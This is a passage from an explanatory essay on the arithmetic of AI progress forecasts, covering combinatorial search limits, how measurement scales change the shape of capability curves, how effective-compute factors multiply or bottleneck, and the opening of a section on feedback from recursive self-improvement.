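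AI might improve the search, but the article describes a model by Agrawal, McHale and Oettl in which the number of combinations eventually overwhelms any searcher. A set of 266 ideas has about 10⁸⁰ subsets, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. If a machine that checked subsets one at a time became a thousand times faster, it could handle only about ten more ideas, because each new idea doubles the number of subsets and 2¹⁰ is 1,024. It would do better by learning which subsets to ignore, but its progress would then depend on how well it chose, which would be hard to predict from the total number of subsets.

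### Jones's limit: the best of many random draws

A count of successful ideas doesn't measure how good they are. The light bulb mattered mainly because it was better than the candle, not because it gave people a second source of light. Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, therefore treats each combination as a recipe with a random quality and assumes that people use only the best one they have found. He writes that when Paul Romer presented calculations about the huge number of possible combinations, George Akerlof is said to have asked whether most of them weren't "like chicken ice cream".

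In Jones's simplest case, the chance that a recipe's quality exceeds x is e⁻ˣ. Each extra point of quality makes recipes that good about 2.7 times rarer. A distribution like this, in which very high values quickly become extremely rare, is called thin-tailed. After K independent draws, the best recipe so far lies roughly at the level that one recipe in K exceeds. Setting e⁻ˣ equal to 1/K gives

x = ln K

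The best of a thousand recipes therefore has a quality of about 6.9, the best of a million about 13.8 and the best of a billion about 20.7. Each thousandfold increase in the number of recipes adds about 6.9 points. The average quality of the best recipe is about 0.58 higher than these figures for large K, but that hardly affects the gains.

The table below applies this formula to the counts of pairs, subsets and orderings, on the generous assumption that someone tests every one.

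| Ingredients | Best of all pairs | Best of all subsets | Best of all orderings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.8 | 6.9 | 15.1 |
| 20 | 5.2 | 13.9 | 42.3 |
| 40 | 6.7 | 27.7 | 110.3 |

Going from 20 ingredients to 40 multiplies the number of subsets by about a million but only doubles the quality of the best subset, because quality here equals the natural logarithm of the number of combinations. The logarithm of 2ⁿ is 0.693n, so each new ingredient adds 0.693 points. The same increase in ingredients multiplies the number of orderings by about 3 × 10²⁹ and makes the best ordering 2.6 times as good. By Stirling's formula, the quality of the best ordering is about n ln n − n, which behaves like n ln n when n is very large. If a system gained one ability a month, its quality would grow linearly with exponential growth in subsets, and only a little faster than linearly with factorial growth in orderings.

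To explain steady exponential growth in the economy, Jones makes n grow exponentially, along with the number of researchers. The number of subsets then grows as a double exponential, but the quality of the best subset grows only exponentially, at the same rate as n.

A normal distribution, or bell curve, has an even thinner tail, so the best draw grows only as the square root of ln K. The number of ingredients has to quadruple for the best subset to become twice as good. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* gives the odds for a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the best recipe so far scores 1, about one new recipe in six beats it. If it scores 5, a researcher has to try more than three million new recipes, on average, to beat it.

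Explosive growth returns if recipe quality has a fat-tailed distribution. In a Pareto distribution, the chance of exceeding x is 1/xᵝ, where β is a constant, so very high values are far less rare than in a thin-tailed distribution. The best of K draws then grows as K to the power 1/β. For β = 2, the best of a million recipes has a quality of about 1,000, compared with 13.8 in the thin-tailed case. The best subset of 20 ingredients has a quality of about 1,000 and the best subset of 40 about a million, so quality grows exponentially with the number of ingredients, n. The quality of the best ordering grows as the square root of n!, from about 1.6 billion at 20 ingredients to 9 × 10²³ at 40.

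Jones proposes a way to tell whether the economy draws its ideas from a distribution with a Pareto tail or a thin one. With a Pareto tail, each improvement tends to be a sizeable percentage gain, so a constant flow of valuable ideas, say 40,000 a year in 1915, 1950 and 1985, is enough for steady growth. With a thin tail, the improvements are small, and steady growth needs more and more of them. Patents, breakthrough patents and academic publications have all risen substantially, which is evidence for a thin tail. But patent counts also depend on patent law and on how readily firms file, and a finding about whole economies may not apply to the skills of an AI system. Jones also assumes that draws are independent, whereas in practice recipes similar to a good one are often worth trying.

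Jones's economy can sort through all 2ⁿ recipes without using resources to test each one, which conflicts with Weitzman's limit. Suppose instead that each test takes a fixed amount of computing power and that the total number of tests doubles every six months. With the exponential tail, the best result improves by ln 2, or 0.69 points, every six months, which is linear growth. With the Pareto tail and β = 2, the best result doubles every year. In both cases, the number of untested combinations makes no difference as long as they don't run out.

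### Combinations as a cost

A large number of combinations can also make a problem harder. A delivery driver with 20 stops can visit them in 20! orders, about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. Checking every order to find the shortest route takes 21 times as much work if the driver adds one more stop. Here the factorial measures the work needed to solve a problem with n stops, and the important question is how many more stops a planner can handle as computing power grows.

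Suppose the available computing power doubles every six months, which is the rate that *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a study of agreements to restrain AI development, assumes for the world's installed AI computing capacity. It then grows fourfold each year. The largest solvable n is the one whose cost just fits the budget:

- If the cost is nᵏ, n grows as the budget to the power 1/k. Its doubling time is k × 6 months, so it doubles every year for n² and every 18 months for n³.
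- If the cost is 2ⁿ, each doubling of the budget adds exactly 1 to n. The solvable size rises by two a year.
- If the cost is n!, going from n to n + 1 takes n + 1 times the budget, which needs log₂(n + 1) doublings.

Each case in the next table starts with just enough computing power to solve a problem of size 20. The table gives the largest whole-number problem size that can be solved with each later computing budget.

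| Years | Computing power | Cost n² | Cost n³ | Cost 2ⁿ | Cost n! |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 4 | 40 | 31 | 22 | 20 |
| 2 | 16 | 80 | 50 | 24 | 20 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 640 | 201 | 30 | 22 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 20,480 | 2,031 | 40 | 24 |

After ten years the budget is about a million times larger in every column. The solvable size has grown a thousandfold where the cost is n², has doubled where it is 2ⁿ and has risen by only four where it is n!. Growth in the factorial case is slower than linear because each step takes a little longer than the last. Going from 20 to 21 takes 26 months, from 24 to 25 takes 28, and from 100 to 101 would take 40. Faster growth in computing power doesn't change these patterns. If computing power doubled every three months, the solvable size with a cost of 2ⁿ would rise by four a year instead of two, which is still linear.

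*From AGI to ASI* similarly concludes that, for AI as a whole, exponential growth in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) could produce linear growth in capability, exponential growth or anything in between. *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes that research capacity grows as the square root of the computing power used for research, which is the same conversion as when the computation required grows as n². Its model also assumes that total computing power doubles every six months, so research capacity doubles every year if research keeps a constant share of that total. Because the model assumes both growth rates, the yearly doubling is not evidence about how fast AI research will speed up.

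The number of steps also depends on the method. In 1962 Michael Held and Richard Karp published a way to find the shortest route in roughly n² × 2ⁿ steps, by storing the best way to cover each subset of stops instead of recomputing it. For 20 stops that is about 420 million steps, compared with 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for checking every order. Ten years of growth in computing power would let a planner who checks every order handle 24 stops instead of 20. The Held–Karp method could handle 49 stops with the original computing power, counting only steps.

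## How the choice of scale changes the shape of the curve

A chess program's progress can be linear or exponential, depending on how one measures its play. The usual measure is the Elo rating. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains that Elo is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, a player's strength in the Bradley-Terry model. That model gives every player a positive number s, and

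odds that A beats B = s(A) / s(B)

Ignoring draws, a player with strength 3 beats a player with strength 1 three times for every loss. A player with strength s has a rating of 400 × log₁₀ s plus a constant, so a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and every 120 points roughly doubles the odds.

Suppose a program starts 240 points below a fixed opponent and gains 120 points a year.

| Year | Lead in Elo points | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
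|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −240 | 0.25 | 20% |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 240 | 4 | 80% |
| 6 | 480 | 16 | 94% |
| 8 | 720 | 63 | 98% |

All three columns describe the same games, but the rating rises in a straight line, the odds double every year and the chance of winning follows an S-curve. Ord mentions papers that contrast linear progress in chess with faster progress elsewhere, and points out that the chess progress could just as well be called exponential. Whether AI progress is exponential likewise depends on the scale used to measure it.

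### Time horizons, index points and percentages

General measures of AI differ in the same way. METR's time horizon has grown roughly exponentially, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year, and scores on individual benchmarks level off as they approach 100%. The same underlying progress could produce all three curves. In the simple version of METR's formula (β = 1), the odds that a system completes a task equal its time horizon divided by the task's length. If a one-hour task replaces the chess opponent, the table describes a system whose horizon doubles every year, from 15 minutes to 63 hours, while its success rate on one-hour tasks rises from 20% to 98%. A real benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks, which makes the S-curve more gradual but leaves its ceiling at 100%.

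A fixed gain in ECI points multiplies the odds of success on a given test item by a fixed factor, just as a fixed gain in Elo points does for the odds of success against a given opponent. METR's fits that begin in 2023 and 2024 imply that the time horizon doubles 2.8 and 4.1 times a year. At 14 ECI points a year, each doubling corresponds to a rise of roughly 3.4 to 5 points.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and gave each system an ability score that does not refer to human time. After they shifted and stretched the scores to fit METR's logarithmic axis, the scores were almost identical to METR's time horizons. The same results therefore show roughly linear growth in the ability scores and exponential growth in minutes of human work.

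The zero point of the index is also arbitrary. A rise from 150 to 164 is a gain of 9%. If Epoch subtracted 100 from every score, the same rise would be from 50 to 64, a gain of 28%, and none of the index's predictions would change. The index's growth can therefore be measured in points per year, but not meaningfully as a percentage or a doubling time. Doubling times are meaningful for time horizons because time horizons have a true zero.

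### How a falling error rate becomes a growing time horizon

Suppose a task is a chain of steps, every step has the same chance q of failure, and a single failure ruins the whole task. The chance of completing n steps is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 1/2 gives the 50% horizon:

n = ln(1/2) / ln(1 − q), or about 0.693/q

The horizon is 69 steps with a 1% chance of failure per step, 138 steps at 0.5%, and 693 at 0.1%. Between the first and last of these, accuracy per step rises from 99% to 99.9%, which would barely show on a chart of percentages, while the horizon becomes ten times longer. If the failure rate halves every six months, the horizon doubles every six months.

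Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this idea to METR's data. He proposed that an AI agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of work, measured by how long a person would take. On this model, the agent's 50% time horizon is a half-life, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a task has a 25% chance of completing one twice as long.

On this model, the 80% horizon should be 32% of the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5). For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's 80% horizon was 15 minutes and its 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of 25%, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. He also drew exponential decay curves over METR's charts for six agents, and they fitted about as well overall as METR's logistic curves, despite having one parameter per agent instead of two. Ord called the evidence suggestive because he had not run a formal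 statistical comparison.

The human results did not fit a constant failure rate. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant rate predicts about 6% success at 12 hours, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. Perhaps people are better at recovering from mistakes. The human data also mix people of different ability, which could produce the same pattern.

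In January 2026 Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull:

chance of success = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

Here t is the task's length, s sets the scale, and κ describes how the failure rate changes as the task goes on. The rate is constant if κ = 1, falls if κ is below 1 and rises if κ is above 1. Hamilton found that κ was below 1 for every AI model and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones. For people, it was about 0.37. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted the result and dropped the assumption of a constant rate.

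The difference matters most for reliable work. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours has a 99% horizon of about 1 minute 44 seconds if its failure rate is constant, but about six seconds if κ = 0.6. The data can't show which figure is right, because they include few tasks so easy that a good model should almost never fail. The Weibull and METR's logistic curve fit about equally well in the middle, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of 20, according to Ord.

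Hamilton's fits also have a problem that Ord had raised in a 2025 footnote. Suppose an agent has a half-life of four hours on the easier half of tasks and 30 minutes on the harder half. At one hour it succeeds on 84% of the easier tasks and 25% of the harder ones, or 55% on average. At two hours it succeeds on 71% and 6%, or 38% on average. A single constant failure rate would have predicted 55% of 55%, or 30%. Someone who saw only the averages would conclude that the failure rate falls as a task goes on, although it is constant within every task.

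Tasks of the same length seem to differ a lot in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian looked at METR's data on repeated attempts by the same system at the same task. The attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% they would expect if tasks of equal length were equally hard.

Repeated attempts can also show whether the failure rate is constant during a task. In the example, the chance that two separate attempts at a one-hour task both succeed is 38%, exactly the same as the chance of completing one two-hour task. The two chances are equal for any mixture of constant rates, provided that the mixture is the same at every task length. If the failure rate fell during a task, failure would be less likely in the second hour than in the first, so the chance of completing a two-hour task would be higher than the chance of succeeding at both one-hour attempts.

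*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) made this comparison with METR's data and found no model with clear evidence of a falling rate. In the older of METR's two data releases, attempts made at different times suggested a rising rate for all five leading models. In the newer release, they did so for only three of five. When Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed people on, none of the ten leading models showed a clear rise.

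Zhao's test assumes that repeated attempts are independent and that longer tasks have the same mix of difficulty as shorter ones, but the data cannot confirm these assumptions. An apparent rise in the failure rate could also mean that difficulty for an AI grows faster than the time people need. The paper is a single-author preprint, and AI assistants did much of its mathematics and code. It gives good reason to doubt that failure rates fall over the course of a task, but only weak evidence that they rise.

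Halving the failure rate at every point in a task doubles the horizon if the rate is constant over the task, but multiplies it by about 3.2 if κ = 0.6. In both cases, the horizon grows exponentially if the failure rate keeps halving at regular intervals.

### The dispute over Mollick's exponential fits

Ethan Mollick, a management professor at the Wharton School, argued in *The Shape of the Thing* (March 2026) that most graphs of AI ability have the same exponential curve as METR's. He fitted exponentials to scores on four benchmarks: GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions), GDPval (comparisons of AI work with that of human experts), Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions) and Pencil Puzzle Bench (20 types of puzzle).

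All four scores are percentages, so they cannot exceed 100%. *Large language models are not improving exponentially*, a reply on Substack, objects that an exponential curve does not account for this limit. Mollick's curve for GDPval was at 87% on 5 March and doubled every 237 days, so it would have passed 100% around 21 April. His GPQA curve had already reached 100%, and he drew it flat from there.

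The reply also objects that the errors fall on one side, whereas points should scatter above and below a well-fitted curve. The latest eight models on the GPQA chart all scored below the curve. On Humanity's Last Exam, the curve was too high for the earliest and latest models and too low for those in between. The GDPval curve fitted closely, but it had only five points, and many other accelerating curves would have fitted them too. The reply concludes that all four charts show logistic growth, which starts out nearly exponential and then slows towards a ceiling.

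The objections to the curves Mollick drew are sound, because a percentage can't keep growing exponentially and a forecast of 110% is an error whatever the underlying trend. But the reply goes too far in treating logistic scores as evidence against exponential improvement. In the chess table, the percentages follow a logistic curve because the odds double every year.

The reply notes that the latest gain on GDPval, from 71% for GPT-5.2 Thinking to 83% for GPT-5.4, was only 12 percentage points, smaller than any before it. That is a slowdown in percentage points, but on another reasonable scale, the odds, the score doubled from 71/29, or 2.4, to 83/17, or 4.9. In chess, that doubling would be worth 120 Elo points.

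Mollick had written on X that "technically" he meant logistic improvement, though the complaint in the reply is that the post itself lacks this caveat. He could have defended a version of his claim by plotting the odds and checking whether they doubled at regular intervals, but with five to nine points per benchmark, that would have been a weak test for at least three of the charts. In an interview with Sana Labs, he introduced an example of AI's progress with the words "you can pick any scale that you want". That is reasonable for showing that AI has improved, since a better system generally scores higher on all of these scales, but not for claims about the shape of the curve, which depends on the scale. He still used the word "exponential" in the title of an October 2026 post, *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)*.

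### Infinite horizons and perfect scores

A time horizon can become infinite even when an agent improves slowly and steadily. Suppose an agent's accuracy per step starts at 99% and rises by 0.1 percentage points every month. Its 50% horizon is 69 steps at the start, 138 in month 5 and 693 in month 9. In month 10, its accuracy reaches 100% and the horizon becomes infinite.

Ord makes this point in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* with the mean time between failures, a standard engineering measure that can go to infinity when reliability reaches only 100%. He calls an infinity that comes from the choice of measure a coordinate singularity, a term from physics. METR's time horizon behaves similarly. An infinite time horizon would mean that a system did the kinds of tasks in METR's collection perfectly, at any length. The system might still be poor at learning on the job or coming up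 with original ideas, which the tasks don't test.

If a curve reaches infinity at a finite date, its logarithm does too. For example, 100/(10 − m), where m is the time in months, equals 10 at the start, 100 at month 9, 1,000 at month 9.9 and 10,000 at month 9.99. Its base-10 logarithms at those times are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and they also pass every finite level before month 10. By contrast, the super-exponential curve e^(0.05t²) stays finite at every date, and its natural logarithm is the polynomial 0.05t².

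Ord shows that the same holds for any two measures if each grows without limit whenever the other does. A forecaster can therefore use either a measure or its logarithm to determine whether a capability curve reaches infinity at a finite date. The result does not apply to accuracy and the time horizon, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

### What would make one scale better than another

Nguyen and Fithian propose several checks for a scale like METR's, including whether human time predicts which tasks an AI can do and whether equal steps on the scale represent equal increases in difficulty. METR's software tasks do well on the first check but less well on the second, because tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold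 increases. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizon itself has grown exponentially.

For some kinds of work, the time a task takes humans is a poor predictor of whether AI will succeed at it. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own finding that the two had little relation on video-understanding tasks, and a study by Mertens and colleagues that found the same for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. A time horizon would be a poor scale for that work, even if its growth followed a regular curve.

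A forecaster interested in the economy needs a scale linked to economic value. Suppose a system's horizon doubles every year, from one hour to two, four and eight. If each doubling adds $10 billion to the value of the work it can do in a year, that value grows linearly. If the value is instead proportional to the horizon, it doubles every year. The time-horizon chart looks the same in both cases, so someone has to measure the value separately. Such a measure should also subtract costs, which benchmark scores usually leave out. On Pencil Puzzle Bench, the top-scoring version of GPT-5.4 cost $8.08 per attempt, while the much weaker o3 cost $0.40.

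Research speed is the most useful scale for judging whether AI will speed up its own development. A company could estimate it by giving similar research projects to teams with and without an AI system and comparing how long they take. A system that halves the time would score 2, and one that cuts it to a quarter would score 4. Time horizons can't replace this measure because, as Ord points out, they measure the duration of tasks rather than the speed of work.

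## When separate improvements multiply and when they only add

AI companies improve their systems by simultaneously spending more on training, buying chips that do more calculations per dollar, and finding methods that need fewer calculations. Forecasters usually combine these gains by multiplying them, which is right only under certain conditions.

### Effective compute

Training compute is the number of calculations a developer uses to train a model. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* measures better software by how much less training compute a developer needs to reach the same capability. If a new method needs only a third as much, efficiency has tripled, and every unit of compute is worth three of the old ones. Effective compute takes this into account:

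effective compute = spending × hardware performance per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

When factors multiply, their growth rates add. If spending grows 10% and hardware performance per dollar grows 20%, their product grows by a factor of 1.1 × 1.2 = 1.32, or 32%. The extra two percentage points come from the 20% growth also applying to the 10% increase in spending. Continuously compounded rates and doublings per year add exactly, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms.

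*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites estimates that spending on compute grows by a factor of 3.7 a year and hardware performance per dollar by about 1.3. Multiplying these gives 4.8, close to a separate estimate that the training compute of leading models grows by a factor of 4.5 a year. The table also lists an estimate of sixfold growth in algorithmic efficiency.

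| Factor | Growth in a year | Doublings in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | 3.7 times | 1.89 |
| Hardware performance per dollar | 1.3 times | 0.38 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 6 times | 2.58 |
| Effective compute | 29 times | 4.85 |

The product of three exponentials is a single, faster exponential, here with a doubling time of about two and a half months. In Epoch AI's simplified picture, a measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. Each doubling adds the same number of points, whichever factor it comes from, so gains that multiply effective compute only add to the index. A 29-fold increase in effective compute each year therefore does not make AI systems 29 times as capable.

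### Estimates of algorithmic efficiency

The sixfold figure comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a December 2025 paper from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. Epoch AI gives its 95% interval as 2-fold to 50-fold a year. An earlier paper, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halves every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold gain per year that is usually rounded to three. Its interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months corresponds to a gain of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold per year.

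Some estimates are higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets 60× a year from a weighted average of trends at different capability levels and 16× from their median. Its author expects about 20× over the next year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×. Epoch AI's newsletter gives a best guess of 10×, including improvements made after the main training run.

The next table keeps the other two factors fixed at 3.7 and 1.3.

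| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Effective compute after one year | After two years | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 9.6 times | 93 times | 3.7 months |
| 3 times | 14 times | 208 times | 3.1 months |
| 6 times | 29 times | 833 times | 2.5 months |
| 50 times | 241 times | about 58,000 times | 1.5 months |

The estimates are poor mainly because companies rarely disclose training compute and few benchmarks last long enough to show a trend. One method compares models that reach similar capability with different amounts of compute. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that happened every month, efficiency would grow by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year. Statistical models avoid such absurd results but have to assume, for example, that all companies have equally good software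 at any given time.

### Gains that overlap

Two improvements multiply only if the second has the same proportional effect after the first as it would have alone. Suppose a system makes 100 errors, and each of two new methods would remove half of them. If the methods work independently, the second removes half of the 50 errors that the first leaves, so 25 remain. If both fix the same 50 errors, the second adds nothing and 50 remain. If each fixes a different 50, none remain.

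The overlap matters just as much for time horizons. In the chain of steps described earlier, two methods that independently halve a 1% failure rate raise the 50% horizon from 69 steps to 277. If both methods fix the same failures, the horizon rises only to 138 steps.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how well real improvements combine. They trained small language models, changed one component at a time, and recorded how much compute each version needed to predict text equally well. If the separate gains had multiplied, all the changes together would have cut the compute needed by a factor of 21.7, but the measured factor was 7.9. That is 3.0 doublings of efficiency instead of 4.4, or about a third fewer. The models were tiny by current standards, and the shortfall may differ for other combinations of improvements.

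A forecaster can also count the same gain twice. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of running leading models at a given level of benchmark performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. That fall already includes cheaper hardware, so multiplying it by hardware progress would count the hardware gains again. To isolate algorithmic progress, the study divided out the hardware gains and used only models that anyone can download, to limit the effect of competition on prices. It estimated that algorithmic efficiency grew about threefold a year.

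### Parts that do not improve

Suppose a job takes ten hours, and a tool makes eight of those hours of work ten times faster. The eight hours shrink to 0.8, but the other two remain. The job now takes 2.8 hours, so it is only 3.6 times faster. In general, if a share p of the work becomes s times faster,

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. With p = 0.8, even an infinitely fast tool leaves two hours of work, so the overall speed-up can't exceed five. The next table shows what happens if the tool's speed doubles every year.

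| Year | Speed on 80% of the work | Speed of the whole job |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 8 | 3.33 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 |
| 5 | 32 | 4.44 |

The tool keeps improving exponentially, but the speed of the whole job levels off, which a chart of the tool's performance would not show.

Multiplying separate gains can also understate the combined gain. If a job consists of two five-hour parts, making either one ten times faster makes the whole job about 1.8 times faster. Multiplying 1.8 by itself gives about 3.3, but making both parts ten times faster makes the whole job ten times faster. The product is too low because each 1.8 figure assumes the other part is still slow.

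*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to algorithms. If training needs two processes and its total compute is the sum of what each uses, improving only one produces a growth spurt that stalls once the other uses most of the compute. The process being improved may also have little room to improve. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

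Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that Anthropic's researchers estimated the company's Mythos model made them four times as productive, while outside analysts thought 1.6 times was more likely. Since research also needs computing power, Todd estimates that a 1.6-fold gain would make AI progress about 1.2 times as fast. Amdahl's law gives that figure if the researchers' work takes up about 44% of the process. On the same assumption, a fourfold gain would make progress 1.5 times as fast, which is consistent with Anthropic's own estimate that the pace less than doubled.

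### Gains that depend on scale

The formula for effective compute treats algorithmic efficiency as one number, the same for small and large compute budgets. Gundlach and colleagues found that the gain from some improvements varies with the budget. They compared the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with the LSTM, an older kind of neural network. The Transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher one.

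They then extended these trends to the training budgets of 2023. At that scale, the improvements in algorithms since 2012 that they could account for reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 3,360. With a very small compute budget, the factor might be only 20. Most of the difference comes from the move to Transformers, and most of the rest from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

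If efficiency depends on scale, spending and algorithmic efficiency are not separate factors. Measured against an LSTM, the efficiency of a series of modern Transformers would grow about 63% a year as training budgets grew 4.1 times a year. This is close to cube-root growth, since the cube root of 4.1 is 1.6. It requires no new discoveries, and it stops if budgets stop growing. Measured against an ordinary Transformer, the same series is twice as efficient at every budget, so its efficiency does not grow.

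This explanation relies on a long extrapolation, because 2023 compute budgets were more than ten thousand times larger than those in the experiments. Epoch AI also notes that capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and suspects that better training data explains more of that improvement. If so, efficiency may keep growing even if training compute doesn't.

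Other gains help a developer catch up but not get ahead. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute, a 33-fold saving. But distillation requires an existing larger model, so a developer can't treat the saving as 33 times more compute and expect to surpass the best existing model.

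Spending can also affect hardware prices. According to Todd, the price of computing power used to fall about 30% a year but rose 30% over about four months in early 2026. A 30% price rise cuts performance per dollar by 23%. If heavier spending by AI companies caused the rise, the higher price offset part of that spending's effect.

### The scale from substitutes to bottlenecks

Economists describe how well one input can replace another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose AI research needs compute K and labour L, both set to 1 at the start and given equal weight. A standard formula for research output is

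output = (½ K^ρ + ½ L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

For σ = 2, ρ is ½. If labour grows tenfold and compute stays at 1, output is (½ + ½ × √10)², or about 4.3. The table repeats the calculation for other values of σ, using limits where the formula would divide by zero.

| σ | Relationship | Labour × 2 | Labour × 10 | Labour × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | Perfect substitutes | 1.5 | 5.5 | 500.5 |
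| 2 | Substitutes | 1.46 | 4.3 | 266 |
| 1 | Output is √(K × L) | 1.41 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 0.5 | Complements | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0 | Strict bottleneck | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When labour and compute are perfect substitutes, their contributions to output add. When the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 1, they multiply, each raised to a power. Below 1 the two inputs are complements, and the one that stays fixed sets a ceiling on output. At σ = 0.5 the formula is the same as Amdahl's law for a job with two equal parts, so increasing only one input can at most double output. At σ = 0 extra labour is useless without extra compute.

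Doubling labour raises output by 33% if the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0.5, and by 46% if σ is 2. A thousandfold increase in labour multiplies output by about 2 in the first case and by about 266 in the second. A forecaster who has only seen modest changes would find it hard to tell which value of σ is right, although the forecast for very large changes depends almost entirely on it.

### Can researchers make up for a shortage of compute?

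Researchers can make do with less computing power by choosing experiments more carefully and learning more from small ones. But small experiments can be misleading. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They looked at how much more compute per employee companies used when wages rose relative to the price of compute. If wages double relative to that price, compute per employee should quadruple if σ is 2 and stay the same if σ is zero.

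They obtained two very different answers:

- When they counted raw compute, σ was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so compute and labour looked like strong substitutes.
- When they counted experiments near the size of the largest current models, σ was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, a strict bottleneck.

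The answers differ because the price of a calculation fell while the price of a large experiment rose. If calculations become ten times cheaper but a leading model takes a hundred times as many, an experiment at that size costs ten times as much. Over the period, companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute. If the relevant price is that of a calculation, they were switching to an input that was getting cheaper, as they would with substitutes. If it is that of a large experiment, they spent more even as the price rose, which suggests that they had no good alternative.

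The data aren't good enough to show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and many of the wages are estimates. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. The results could be wrong if the true ratio changed, though not if it was merely a different constant. The large-experiment estimate is especially vulnerable because the assumption makes the number of experiments constant.

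Work published in 2026 has not resolved the disagreement. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 findings inconclusive. In a July research note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill wrote that shortages of data, compute or experiments could each make an acceleration fizzle out, but that there was no "overwhelming" evidence for any of these.

Tadepalli asks instead how well AI systems can replace human researchers. In his model, compute runs those AI systems, whereas in Whitfill and Wu's it is used for training runs and experiments. He found no direct estimate of σ for this substitution. Earlier growth models used values between 0.5 and 0.67, based on data about machines and workers in the whole economy. Tadepalli uses 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83. All these values are below 1, so using any of them assumes some bottleneck from the start. In the equal-weight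 formula above, the ceiling on output when one input is fixed is 2^(σ/(1 − σ)), which is 2 for σ = 0.5, about 3 for σ = 0.61 and about 30 for σ = 0.83. The severity of the bottleneck is therefore very uncertain, even among models that assume one.

### Multiplication without feedback

A product of several factors grows exponentially only if the factors' growth rates keep adding up to the same total. In practice, the factors must each keep growing exponentially, unless one happens to speed up just as another slows down. If three factors each start at 1 and gain 1 a year, their product goes 1, 8, 27, 64, which is polynomial growth. Ten one-off doublings over ten years multiply a quantity by 1,024, but the growth ends with the last doubling. A product of S-curves also levels off once all its factors have.

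If spending on training stopped growing but hardware still improved by a factor of 1.3 a year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of six, effective compute would grow by a factor of 7.8 a year instead of 29. If algorithmic efficiency depended mostly on scale, growth would slow much more. Gundlach and colleagues attribute only a 2.6-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, or about 9% a year, to improvements that work equally well at any scale. The cube-root effect of cheaper hardware would add another 9%, and effective compute would grow by a factor of only about 1.5 a year.

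None of these calculations includes feedback. The effects of spending, hardware and algorithms multiply even if each improves for unrelated reasons. Feedback begins when greater capability makes one of these factors grow faster, for example when better AI systems help researchers find more efficient algorithms.

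## When progress speeds up further progress

The simplest equation for this kind of feedback is

rate of progress = k × (level)^r

The level is whatever is improving, such as algorithmic efficiency. The constant k sets the pace at the start, and the power r, called the returns parameter, sets how strongly the level affects its own growth. Dividing both sides by the level gives the relative growth rate, k × (level)^(r − 1). As the level rises, this rate stays at k if r is 1, falls if r is below 1, and rises if r is above 1.

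### Solving the equation for three values of r

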